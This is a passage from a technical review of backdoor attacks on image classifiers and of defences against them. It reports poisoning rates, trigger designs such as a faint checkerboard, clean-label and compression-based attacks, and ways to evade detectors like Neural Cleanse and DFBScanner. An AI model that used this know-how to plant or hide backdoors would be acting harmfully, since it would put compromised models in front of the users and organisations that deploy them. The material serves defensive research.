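Abad and colleagues trained more than 10,000 backdoored networks to find out which properties of a trigger matter most. They started with networks pretrained on a large photograph collection and retrained only the final layers, usually just the last one, on poisoned data. The triggers were squares with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, and the poisoning rates ran from 0.5% to 2%. The largest trigger therefore had four times the area of the smallest, and the highest poisoning rate produced four times as many poisoned images as the lowest.

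The trigger's size affected the ASR more than the poisoning rate did. With a black square in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, increasing the square's side from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the ASR of one network, ResNet, from 40% to more than 90%. With the largest squares, the poisoning rate hardly mattered. The 3 × 3 square that Wang and colleagues put on CIFAR-10 images is 9.4% of the image's width, larger than any in this study, which may help to explain why it worked so well with few poisoned images.

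Abad and colleagues report an ASR of about 10% for many of the failed attacks on ten-class datasets. They appear to count images that already belong to the target class, so a network with no backdoor would also score about 10%.

The best trigger position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in a corner than in the middle, where they compete with the digit or object. On TinyImageNet, squares mostly failed in the corners but worked in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are usually off-centre. Colour also mattered. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image had little effect because the corner is already black.

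Less visible triggers needed more poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest ASR was 99% for the square, 90% for SSBA and 59% for the warp. At 0.5%, SSBA reached 50% and the warp 12%. Abad and colleagues conclude that such attacks may be impractical for someone who can alter only a little data. Their test made the attacks harder, though, because a network with frozen early layers can't learn new features for detecting a slight warp. They found that backdoors are easier to plant in a network trained from scratch.

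An attacker who enlarges the patch to make up for a low poisoning rate risks detection. Wu and colleagues found that larger squares made stronger attacks but were easier for defences to find.

### Clean-label attacks

A frog labeled "truck" will look wrong to anyone who checks the dataset, even if the trigger is well hidden. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "truck", the attacker adds the trigger to photographs of trucks and leaves their labels alone. Once the network is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a photograph of a frog and hopes the network will output "truck".

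This limits how many images the attacker can poison. The poisoning rate can't exceed the target class's share of the training set, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100.

A more serious difficulty is that training puts little pressure on the network to learn the trigger. If a frog with a white square is labelled "truck", learning the square greatly reduces the loss. But if the image shows a truck, the network can classify it correctly without using the square, so the loss is already low and learning the square barely reduces it.

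Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by making the trucks harder for the classifier to recognise before they add the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes their two methods. The first uses a generative network to produce an image partway between each truck and another image, far enough from the truck that its features no longer help the classifier much, but not so far that a person would question the label. The second adds an adversarial perturbation.

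For the second method, Turner and colleagues allowed each image to change by up to 300, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 3,072 colour values. A change of 300 spread evenly would shift each value by about 5 levels out of 255. Both methods succeeded much more often than adding a patch to unmodified target-class images.

They also checked that the networks relied on the trigger for the intended reason. Throughout training, they measured the loss on the poisoned images with the trigger left out. The loss stayed high, so the networks could not recognise these images by their content and needed the trigger to classify them correctly.

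*Deep Learning Backdoors* objects that the trigger in both methods is still plainly visible. That is true of the full-strength pattern, but Turner and colleagues also tested fainter versions. A later attack by Saha and colleagues keeps the trigger out of the training images, so it stays secret until the attacker uses it. According to *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker makes small changes to target-class images until their activations resemble those of source-class images with the trigger on them.

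### Twenty images with a faint checkerboard

Unlike Turner and colleagues, Yang and colleagues leave the object intact and look for a faint pattern so unlike natural photographs that a network will learn it even though it doesn't need it to classify the images.

They start from a standard statistical measure that compares the shift a pattern causes with the natural variation between images. A shift in a direction in which photographs rarely vary is easier to detect than an equally large shift in a common one. Calculating this exactly would require the training data, so they assume only that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. The score for a pattern g, whose values lie between −1 and 1, then becomes

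λ × (sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over all neighbouring pixels i and j) + β × (sum of gᵢ² over all pixels),

where λ and β are positive constants. A squared difference can't exceed 4, which it reaches when one pixel is +1 and its neighbour is −1. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches this maximum for every horizontal and vertical pair at once, and the only other pattern that does is the same checkerboard with its signs reversed. The attacker adds it to the image at strength α:

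T(x) = x + α × g,

with any values that go out of range cut back to the limit. At the strength used on CIFAR-10, each pixel becomes lighter or darker by 10 levels out of 255.

They applied this trigger to 20 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class, or 0.04% of the training set, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The trained network assigned 95.72% of triggered images from the other nine classes to the target class, averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for a network trained on unaltered data. The mean ASR was 93.04% when they targeted each of the ten classes in turn. With a single poisoned image, the ASR was 74.41%.

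These results are surprising because clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned images than attacks that change labels. Wang and colleagues needed 100 mislabelled images with a white square to reach 87.8%. But the square covers under 1% of the image and the checkerboard covers all of it, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

The mathematics shows which pattern is most unusual under the stated assumption, but not whether a network will learn it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared several patterns, each on 20 images at the same strength.

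| Pattern | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Checkerboard with 2 × 2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Pattern computed from the training images, any colours | 10.23% |
| Pattern computed from the training images, brightness only | 93.48% |
| Checkerboard with single pixels | 95.72% |

The pattern computed from real images with any colours allowed was among the worst, although it should have been the best by the original measure. Limiting the search to brightness raised the attack success rate from 10.23% to 93.48%. So the measure alone doesn't explain the attack's success, and much of that success comes from the restriction to brightness, which Yang and colleagues justify on general grounds.

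They also ran earlier clean-label attacks with the same number of poisoned images and the same limit on visible change. On CIFAR-10, none of the attacks subject to that limit had a success rate above 11% when the trigger was as strong as in training. Turner and colleagues' adversarial method scored 0.57%. Most of these attacks were designed to use more poisoned images, so the comparison shows how little data the checkerboard needs but doesn't show that the older attacks never work.

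The attack needed more poisoned examples when the images were larger. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, poisoning 520 images gave an attack success rate of 83.76%, while poisoning 460 gave 59.23%. Yang and colleagues describe 520 images as a poisoning rate of only 0.4%, but those images make up 40% of the target class.

Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were less vulnerable. ViT-Small had an ASR of 35.77% with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100. Transformers probably aren't resistant in general, since one pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the 100 classes reached 79.21%. Yang and colleagues think the small transformers had too little data to learn either task well.

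The checkerboard is an exception to the rule that networks learn poisoned images first. The loss on the 20 poisoned images was about the same as or higher than the loss on clean images. That makes sense for a clean-label attack, because the trigger doesn't help the network learn an image sooner when the object already predicts the label.

### Changing only the labels

Companies often collect their own photographs and pay an outside firm to label them. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a dishonest labeller who can't alter the images and can falsify only a small share of the labels.

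The attacker has to find a trigger that is already in the data. For example, the paper describes labeling every photograph taken on a cloudy day as the target class, so that the network learns to associate clouds with it. The paper also mentions earlier work on classifiers that list everything in a picture, where the trigger was a combination of objects such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. An attacker can't easily add a pedestrian or a cloudy sky to an existing photograph, so the paper looks for a feature that takes only a tiny edit to create.

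For CIFAR-10, that feature is a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom right 3 × 3 square, with random weights. The attacker ranks the training images by this sum and gives the top 5% the target label. These images come from all classes and have nothing in common that a person could see. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adjusts those nine pixels until the sum is high enough.

The paper measures success separately for images that have the feature naturally and for images that the attacker edits.

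| Dataset and network | ASR, natural images | ASR, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

The low figures for edited images come partly from a strict limit on how much the attacker may change. At a poisoning rate of 2%, most edited images failed to trigger the backdoor.

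A trigger that occurs naturally must reduce clean accuracy somewhat, though the paper calls the effect slight. If 5% of the 10,000 test images have the feature, about 450 of them belong to other classes, and the ResNet20 network assigns 89.9% of those to the target class. That makes about 400 wrong answers, or 4 percentage points, though the network would have misclassified some of these images anyway.

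### Compression and blur

Experiments usually pass poisoned images straight to the training program, but real datasets are mostly stored in compressed formats such as JPEG, which save space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice. Faint triggers often consist of such detail.

In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both clean and poisoned images before training. They tested the warping attack and two others with nearly invisible triggers: FTrojan, which alters the image's fine frequencies, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours. All three have a high ASR without compression. The second and third columns below give the ASR on CIFAR-10 after ordinary compression. The last column gives the ASR when the attacker controlled the compression and saved the trigger's fine detail more accurately.

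| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18, attacker controls compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.53% | 10.71% | 94.91% |
| BppAttack | 44.17% | 13.07% | 96.23% |
| Warp | 77.58% | 16.74% | 98.43% |

Li and colleagues say the warp did better on ResNet-18 because it deforms the image and so depends less on fine detail. The MobileNetV2 result shows that an attacker can't rely on this advantage. Two clean-label attacks, tested on traffic signs, fell to 10.04% and 17.27%.

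The recovery in the last column may not come entirely from the original triggers. Saving some parts of an image more accurately than others also leaves a pattern. Li and colleagues treated clean images similarly so that this pattern would not predict the target class. When they left out the original trigger but kept the special compression, the ASR was still between 40% and 48%. They consider this a large drop that confirms the role of the original trigger, but it also suggests that the network learned something from the compression.

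They then designed an attack whose only trigger is uneven compression. The attacker saves alternate regions of the poisoned images at higher and lower quality, and the victim opens the files with ordinary software. The attack reached an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. On traffic signs, one version still reached 95.65% after another JPEG compression at the default quality, while the rescued FTrojan trigger fell to 17.87%.

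Blurring also removes fine detail. It averages neighbouring pixels, so the light and dark pixels of a checkerboard cancel out. Yang and colleagues found that a strong blur reduced the checkerboard's ASR on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, but a weak blur had no effect. When they switched to the coarser 2 × 2 blocks and poisoned 100 images instead of 20, the ASR under strong blur rose to between 51% and 71%, so an attacker who expects blurring can partly compensate for it.

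### Angle, light and printed stickers

Photographing a physical trigger changes how it looks in ways that adding a trigger with editing software doesn't. Abbasi and colleagues report that real objects such as sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts can work very well as triggers, but that how well they work depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality. The test that used a single photograph of a Post-it note on a stop sign didn't measure the effect of any of these factors.

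*BadCLIP++* (2026) compares several backdoors using printed stickers, on models that learn from images paired with text. An ordinary printer shifts the trigger's colours, roughens its edges and slightly alters its size. The BadNets patch became much less effective when the camera was at an angle or the object was off-centre, and the BadCLIP attack worked less well when the lighting changed or the sticker was partly covered. The paper's own trigger, which resembles a QR code, remained the most effective under these changes. The paper reports these results through example photographs rather than success rates, so they indicate which changes interfere with an attack but not how often.

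An attacker can avoid some of these problems by not relying on a printed pattern. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relationship between objects as the trigger in object detectors, which locate objects in video. In the paper's own tests, the attack succeeded almost every time across a range of lighting, angles and distances, and about 5% less often at the most extreme angles and distances. These figures don't carry over directly to a classifier that gives one label to a whole image.

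Physical triggers are also hard to switch off. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a trigger for traffic signs, notes that a sticker affects every passing vehicle that has a backdoored network, whether or not the attacker wants it to, and that someone has to return to remove it. Projecting a laser dot onto the sign from a distance would solve both problems, but people can see the dot and may trace it back to the attacker.

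## Finding a backdoor by testing every class as the target

Someone who downloads a trained classifier may not have its training data or know what a trigger would look like. But they do have the list of classes, which includes the target class in an all-to-one attack. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests every class. For each one, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images from all the other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

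Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion. The defender needs the network's weights, some correctly labeled clean images and a fair amount of computing power, but not the attacker's training data.

### Searching for the smallest mask

Wang, Yao and colleagues describe a possible trigger with the same formula as patches and blends, where Δ is the pattern and m is the mask of values between 0 and 1:

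A(x) = m × Δ + (1 − m) × x.

To test class t, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimize

(average of −ln q over the clean images) + λ × |m|,

where q is the probability that the network gives to class t for the changed image, and |m| is the sum of all the mask values. The first part falls as more images move to class t. The second part grows with every pixel the pattern covers, so it favours small patterns. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern still moves more than 99% of the images.

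The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and gradient descent changes the mask and the pattern. The mask can take fractional values because gradient descent works in small steps, and a mask made only of 0s and 1s couldn't change gradually.

Every class has some pattern that sends images to it, even in a network without a backdoor. For example, the defender could set the whole mask to 1 and replace every image with the same photograph of a truck. Sun and Kolter, following earlier work, describe the search as finding the smallest universal adversarial patch, and networks without backdoors have those too. Finding a pattern therefore isn't enough to show that a network has a backdoor, and the defender has to compare the patterns' sizes across classes.

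The comparison works because the attacker's own trigger is one of the candidates. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels. A mask that is 1 on those 16 pixels and 0 elsewhere has |m| = 16, and with a white pattern it sends almost every image to the target class, so the smallest mask for that class can't be larger than 16. The other classes have no trained-in trigger, so a pattern for one of them has to outweigh the image's own content, which usually takes many more pixels.

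In practice, the trigger's size is only an approximate upper limit on the size of the mask the search finds. The mask may be larger if the search requires a 99% success rate and the attacker's trigger works on only 97% of images, or if gradient descent stops before it reaches the smallest mask. The mask may also be much smaller than the trigger.

### Deciding which mask is too small

The defender now has one mask size per class and needs a rule for deciding when the smallest is suspicious. Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose the mask sizes for a network with ten classes are 12, 88, 91, 93, 95, 97, 100, 102, 105 and 110.

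1. The median is 96, halfway between 95 and 97.
2. The distances from the median are 84, 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 14. The median of these distances is 5.5.
3. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.4826 gives 8.15. This factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. The class with the mask of 12 scores 84 ÷ 8.15, or about 10.3.

This class scores above the threshold of 2, so the defender reports it as the target. The class with a mask size of 110 scores only 1.7, and even a higher score would not have made it a suspect, because only unusually small masks suggest a backdoor.

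With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the class at 12 would score only about 2.9, because its own tiny mask lowers the mean to 89.3 and raises the standard deviation to 26.5.

### Six backdoored networks

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves with an all-to-one attack, poisoning at least 10% of the training data with a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image. The attack success rate was above 97% in each. The other two networks came from researchers who had developed a different attack that designs the trigger to excite particular neurons and doesn't need the original training data. Those triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

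The table compares the size of the attacker's trigger with that of the mask the search recovered for the target class. Size is the sum of the mask values, so each pixel of a solid patch adds 1.

| Network | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
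| VGG faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| VGG faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six backdoored networks contained a class with a score above 3, and no class in the matching clean networks reached 2. The result was the same when the search used half of the test images instead of the training images. This is good evidence that the method can work, but six networks are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail. There were even fewer clean networks, because the two backdoored VGG networks started from the same clean one.

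Besides the real target, the method flagged one other class in the VGG network with the square trigger and 23 in the YouTube network. Wang, Yao and colleagues think these classes really are easier to attack, so a warning about them is useful. Chance is another possible explanation. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of non-target classes would fall below the threshold, or about 29 of 1,282. But the method flagged no classes in the clean YouTube network, so chance can't fully explain the result.

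The search identified the target better than it recovered the trigger. In the four networks with white squares, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the two VGG networks, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that tuning particular neurons also affects others, so that many patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest. The mismatch matters less for detection than for their repair step, which retrains the network on images with the recovered pattern.

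### The cost of testing every class

Testing one class of the YouTube network took 14.6 seconds on average, so testing all 1,283 took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang, Yao and colleagues put the time for the larger VGG networks at up to 17 days.

Stopping most of the searches early reduced the computing time. After about ten rounds, the list of the 100 classes with the smallest masks had mostly settled. The researchers completed the search only for those 100 and for another 100 chosen at random, which they needed to estimate the usual mask size. The whole procedure took 1.3 hours for the YouTube network and gave the target class a score of 3.92, compared with 3.91 from the full searches.

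The search time grows much faster with the number of classes if the defender can't assume an all-to-one attack. A one-to-one trigger affects only images of its source class, so a search that uses images from every class can't be expected to find it. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose searching for a separate pattern for each pair of source and target classes, and they detected a one-to-one backdoor in a digit network by doing so. Ten digits have only 90 such pairs, but a face classifier with 1,283 classes has more than 1.6 million, which would take about 278 days to search at 14.6 seconds per pair. They suggest that testing classes in groups could greatly reduce this time, but they did not test the idea.

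### One clean image instead of many

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that sends many clean images to the target class, because a search on one image could return an ordinary adversarial example instead of the trigger. Sun and Kolter found a way to search with a single image.

The method makes 40 copies of the image, each with random noise added, runs the network on each copy and averages the outputs. A change that depends on the exact pixel values of one image tends to stop working under the noise, while a strong trigger keeps working. The method then changes the image by following the gradient of the averaged output towards the suspected class, with a fixed limit on the total change and no mask or size penalty.

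Because the size of the change is fixed in advance, the defender can't look for an unusually small pattern. Sun and Kolter instead add the change found on one image to other clean images. This usually moves those images to the class being tested if it is the real target, but hardly ever does for other classes.

Sun and Kolter tested four backdoored classifiers and compared the patterns that different methods recovered from one image. Two of the classifiers recognised the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, one with a nine-pixel trigger and the other with a single-pixel trigger. On both, the patterns from Sun and Kolter's method had an average attack success rate of 99.5%, while those from Neural Cleanse had a rate of 0%. On the other two classifiers, the rates were about 88% for Sun and Kolter's method and 12% and 16% for Neural Cleanse. The comparison gave every method the correct target class, so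 it measured the quality of the patterns and not the ability to detect a backdoor.

In a separate test, the method identified the correct target class in all four classifiers, though one of them had only two classes. Sun and Kolter tested no clean classifiers, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. A pattern with a high attack success rate may not be the attacker's trigger. In the two-class network, the real trigger worked on 54% of images and the recovered pattern on 88%. The method is limited to patches, and Sun and Kolter expect it to fail on warps and photo filters.

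### Large and faint triggers

The test can miss a large trigger, because the target's mask may no longer be smaller than the others. Wang, Yao and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs. Once it grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target's mask was about as large as those of the other classes, and its score fell below the threshold. The limit was 18% for the digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because with more classes, moving every image into a class other than the target usually takes a larger pattern.

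An attacker can make a trigger large without using a large patch. A picture blended over a whole traffic sign at α = 0.2 has a mask value of 0.2 at each of 1,024 pixels. These values sum to about 205, slightly more than the 196 of a 14 × 14 square, although a person would barely notice the blend. The search might still find a smaller mask that works, but it isn't guaranteed to. The formula also doesn't cover triggers that warp the image.

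Later detectors also compare the classes, but they look for signs of a backdoor other than a small mask. FeatureRE searches for a change in the network's inner activations. For each class, MM-BD starts from random noise and searches for an input that raises that class's score as far as possible above the others. A backdoor can make this gap unusually large for its target class. MM-BD needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's shape.

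*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other detectors on 1,200 backdoored networks and 210 clean ones. The networks covered four datasets, 12 architectures and ten attacks, including patches, blends and warps. BARBIE, a detector from 2025, examines the later layers and detects whether a network has a backdoor, but doesn't identify the target class. DFBScanner is Yu and colleagues' own method.

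| Detector | Backdoored networks detected | Clean networks flagged | Time per CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 13.8% | 383 seconds |
| FeatureRE | 44% | 12.9% | 381 seconds |
| MM-BD | 39% | 21.4% | 16 seconds |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59.0% | 177 seconds |
| DFBScanner | 97% | 1.0% | 0.001 seconds |

Yu and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but their results for the four datasets average 58%. Both figures are far below the six out of six in the original experiments. On the digit networks, where the only attack was the BadNets patch, Neural Cleanse still detected every backdoor and flagged no clean network. On CIFAR-10, where the benchmark used all ten attacks, its detection rate was 53%.

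FeatureRE and MM-BD make fewer assumptions about the trigger than Neural Cleanse but did worse in this comparison. Yu and colleagues retuned the thresholds of Neural Cleanse and MM-BD for each combination of dataset and architecture, so badly chosen thresholds are unlikely to explain the result. But they have an interest in the outcome, and the figures for the older methods come only from their own reruns.

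### Scanning the last layer in a millisecond

DFBScanner doesn't search for a trigger. It doesn't run the network on any images either, and only reads the weights of the last layer. That layer computes a score for each class i as

sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ,

where h is the list of activations from the layer before, wᵢ is the list of weights for class i and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. When the network trains on a poisoned image with the target label t, the cross-entropy loss changes the weights and the bias for class t by

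η × (1 − q) × h  and  η × (1 − q),

where η is the step size and q is the probability the network currently gives to class t. Early in training q is close to zero, so these steps are large, and if the trigger adds similar activations to every poisoned image, they add up in the target's weights.

Yu and colleagues found that backdoors leave different traces in different networks. Some attacks raised the average weight of the target class. A blended trigger in one ResNet-18 left the weights looking fairly ordinary but gave the target the largest bias of any class. In other networks, only the spread of the weights was unusual. An earlier detector that used only the average weight found 64% of the backdoors in the benchmark.

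DFBScanner combines up to 62 measurements for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias. It averages them into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean networks. If the two lists differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target. Because it compares against clean networks, DFBScanner can work even when most classes are targets. Yu and colleagues tested it on 120 networks with all-to-all backdoors, in which every class is a target, and it detected all of them.

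Even with 200 classes, a scan takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, while Neural Cleanse would need more than 24 hours. But the scanner needs extensive preparation. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the measurements and thresholds for each architecture and dataset. The backdoored networks contained the same kinds of attack as the benchmark. When they prepared the scanner with only half of the attacks, it still detected 88% to 100% of the backdoors, depending on the dataset.

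The scanner can also work without this preparation if the defender has a batch of networks with the same architecture and training data, most of them clean. It looks for networks whose scores differ from those of the rest of the batch. With three backdoored networks in each batch, it detected 51 of the 54 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones.

Yu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.95% alongside a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored networks, but that rate comes from the smaller set of 210 clean networks. On the full set of 382, the false-alarm rate was 4.19% and the detection rate was 97.22%. At these rates, if a website hosted 10,000 networks and 100 had backdoors, the scanner would detect about 97 of them and also flag about 415 clean ones, so about four out of five warnings would be false.

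An attacker who knows about the scanner can avoid it. Yu and colleagues first trained a clean network, then froze its last layer and trained only the earlier layers on poisoned data. The detection rate fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The attack success rate also dropped by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3, which many attackers would probably accept. The method requires control over the training, so someone who can only poison a dataset can't use it.

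### Backdoors without a trigger pattern

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, consider attacks that have no trigger pattern for a search to recover. The attacker adds training images of something outside the network's task and gives them all the target label. For example, a network that sorts animals and vehicles might learn to label any picture of fruit as a horse. The whole picture is the trigger, so no small change turns a clean image into a triggered one.

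In one scenario, a consumer protection agency suspects a company that trains networks for customers. The agency poses as a customer and orders a network, specifying the data and training procedure. It also trains 28 networks of its own, 14 clean and 14 with semantic backdoors. The agency only checks whether the delivered network behaves like the clean ones, so it doesn't need to guess which pictures the company uses.

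Berta and colleagues compare two networks by running both on the same images and measuring the angle between their lists of class scores for each image. The distance between the networks is the standard deviation of these angles over all the images. The suspect network's score is its median distance from the clean networks, and the agency uses its own 28 networks to choose the threshold.

This comparison can reveal a semantic backdoor because the backdoor affects more than the attacker's chosen pictures. Many of the backdoored networks also tended to assign other kinds of unfamiliar images to the target class.

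In the main test, each of the 28 networks was judged using the other 27 as references. The table gives the number of correct verdicts for CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 14 right on average. K-Arm is a later trigger-inversion detector that looks for small triggers, and SODA is an earlier method for semantic backdoors. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to fool the network, so that it learns to resist them. The fractions are the largest change allowed to a colour value.

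| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, 4/255 | Adversarial training, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean networks, test images | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| K-Arm | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| SODA | 15 | 16 | 23 |

Berta and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse, but they tested K-Arm, which checks for the same sign and which they describe as generally the better detector. K-Arm failed, as one would expect when there is no small trigger to find. The perfect scores may overstate accuracy, because with only 28 networks, a detector with a true accuracy of 90% could plausibly get them all right.

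They also attacked all ten classes of each network at once, using a different kind of picture for each. This leaves no majority of clean classes for a detector that compares the classes of one network with each other. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness when many classes have their own triggers. SODA got 16 of 28 right on networks with ordinary training and 17 of 28 on networks with adversarial training. The comparison with clean networks got all 28 right in both cases, since ten backdoors change a network more than one does.

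The company can make detection harder by training the backdoored network to imitate the outputs of a clean one on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues added 15 such networks to a test set of 50. Comparing outputs on ordinary test images gave only 37 correct verdicts, even with 180 reference networks.

They raised the number of correct verdicts to 43 of 50 by using images generated from the suspect network itself. For each class, they searched for realistic images that the network confidently put in that class but that produced very different activations from the class's training images. In a network that labelled fruit and vegetables as horses, the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit. This method still tests every class, but it searches for any unusual image that the network puts in the class, rather than for a small patch.

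The generated images worked poorly on a task with 100 faces, where they gave about 15 correct verdicts out of 28, barely better than guessing, while the ordinary training images gave about 24. The method takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one network. It also doesn't work when the company trains on private data, because the agency then can't train its own clean networks for comparison. A company might also fail the test just because it trained for less time than agreed.

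### Backdoors that are inactive during the scan

All of these detectors examine a network at one moment and are designed to find a backdoor that is already complete. An attacker might add one later, for example by flipping a few of the bits that store the weights of a running network. A scanner as fast as DFBScanner can check the network again. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 40 networks with backdoors of this kind, and it detected all 40 in about 0.2 milliseconds each.

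Repeated scanning helps only if the finished backdoor leaves traces that the scanner can detect. The attack in *BadBone* (2026) plants a backdoor that stays inactive until the user adapts the network to a new task. Neural Cleanse and another scanner found no backdoor in any of the six networks poisoned by this attack, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues report that leading model scanners also miss a backdoor split between the network and the hardware it runs on.

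### Undetectable backdoors

Experiments can show that a particular scanner misses an attack, but not that every possible scanner would. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove results of this stronger kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They assume a dishonest training service and a defender who can use any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

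A defender who can only submit inputs and see the outputs may be unable to find a backdoor. If secure digital signatures exist, as almost all cryptographers believe, a training service can add a backdoor to any classifier so that this defender can't find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. The service can then use a secret key to change the label of any input by altering it slightly. This doesn't rule out detection by Neural Cleanse or DFBScanner, because both have access to the weights.

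Another result covers defenders who have the weights and even the training data, but it applies to a much narrower group of networks, in which the first layer's random weights never change and training adjusts only the last layer. The service draws the random weights from a specially designed distribution. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard to solve. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell these weights from ordinary random ones.

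The two proofs show that having few classes to test can't guarantee detection. A defender can test both possible targets of a two-class classifier, but for each one they still have to find an input that activates the backdoor or some trace of it in the weights. Neither proof shows that a ResNet or a vision transformer trained on poisoned images can hide its backdoor from someone who has the weights. The proofs also require an attacker who controls the training, so they don't cover someone who only publishes a poisoned dataset.

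## Detecting poisoned training images and triggered inputs

A defender can look for poisoned images before or during training, or for triggered images among the inputs to the deployed network. In both cases the defender can examine the attacker's images, unlike someone scanning a trained network.

A defender who filters a training set needs the whole dataset, control over the training and enough computing power to train the network more than once. Checking the inputs to a running network requires much less, often only the network's output probabilities and some clean images. But this leaves the backdoor in the network, so the defender has to check every image for as long as the network is in use.

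### Two groups under one label

A network trained on poisoned data labels a photograph of a truck "truck" because of the truck, and a frog with a white square "truck" because of the square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the activations should differ even though the label is the same. (This is a different group from the one behind the sunglasses attack.) Their method has four steps:

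1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset, accepting that it may learn a backdoor.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the class into two groups with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats.

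K-means splits every class into two groups, even if the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to make this decision, using ten classes, including one from a text classifier.

Comparing the sizes of the groups takes the least computation. Classes with 15% poisoned images split 15 to 85, while clean classes split more evenly, at most 30 to 70. But a class with 30% poisoned images split 29 to 71, almost the same as the most uneven clean class. Silhouette scores, which measure how well separated the groups are, also overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

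The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. A network trained without the poisoned frogs should classify most of them as frogs, but it should still recognise clean trucks that were left out of its training. Chen and colleagues divided the number of images classified under their given label by the number classified under the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The check requires an extra training run for each group.

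On MNIST with 10% poison, k-means put 99.97% of the images in the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels got only 58.6% right, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method also worked on a varied target class, with 99.9% accuracy when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. After finding the poisoned images, they gave them their true labels and continued training. This repaired a digit network in 14 epochs, while training from scratch took 80.

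Activation clustering can handle attacks with more than one target class because it examines each class separately. The MNIST attack, for example, was all-to-all, so every class was a target. The method needs poisoned images to make up a fair share of a class, and these experiments used about 10% or more. The 20 checkerboard images that were enough for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 make up only 0.4% of their class. With so few, k-means might well split the class by some natural difference, such as front and side views.

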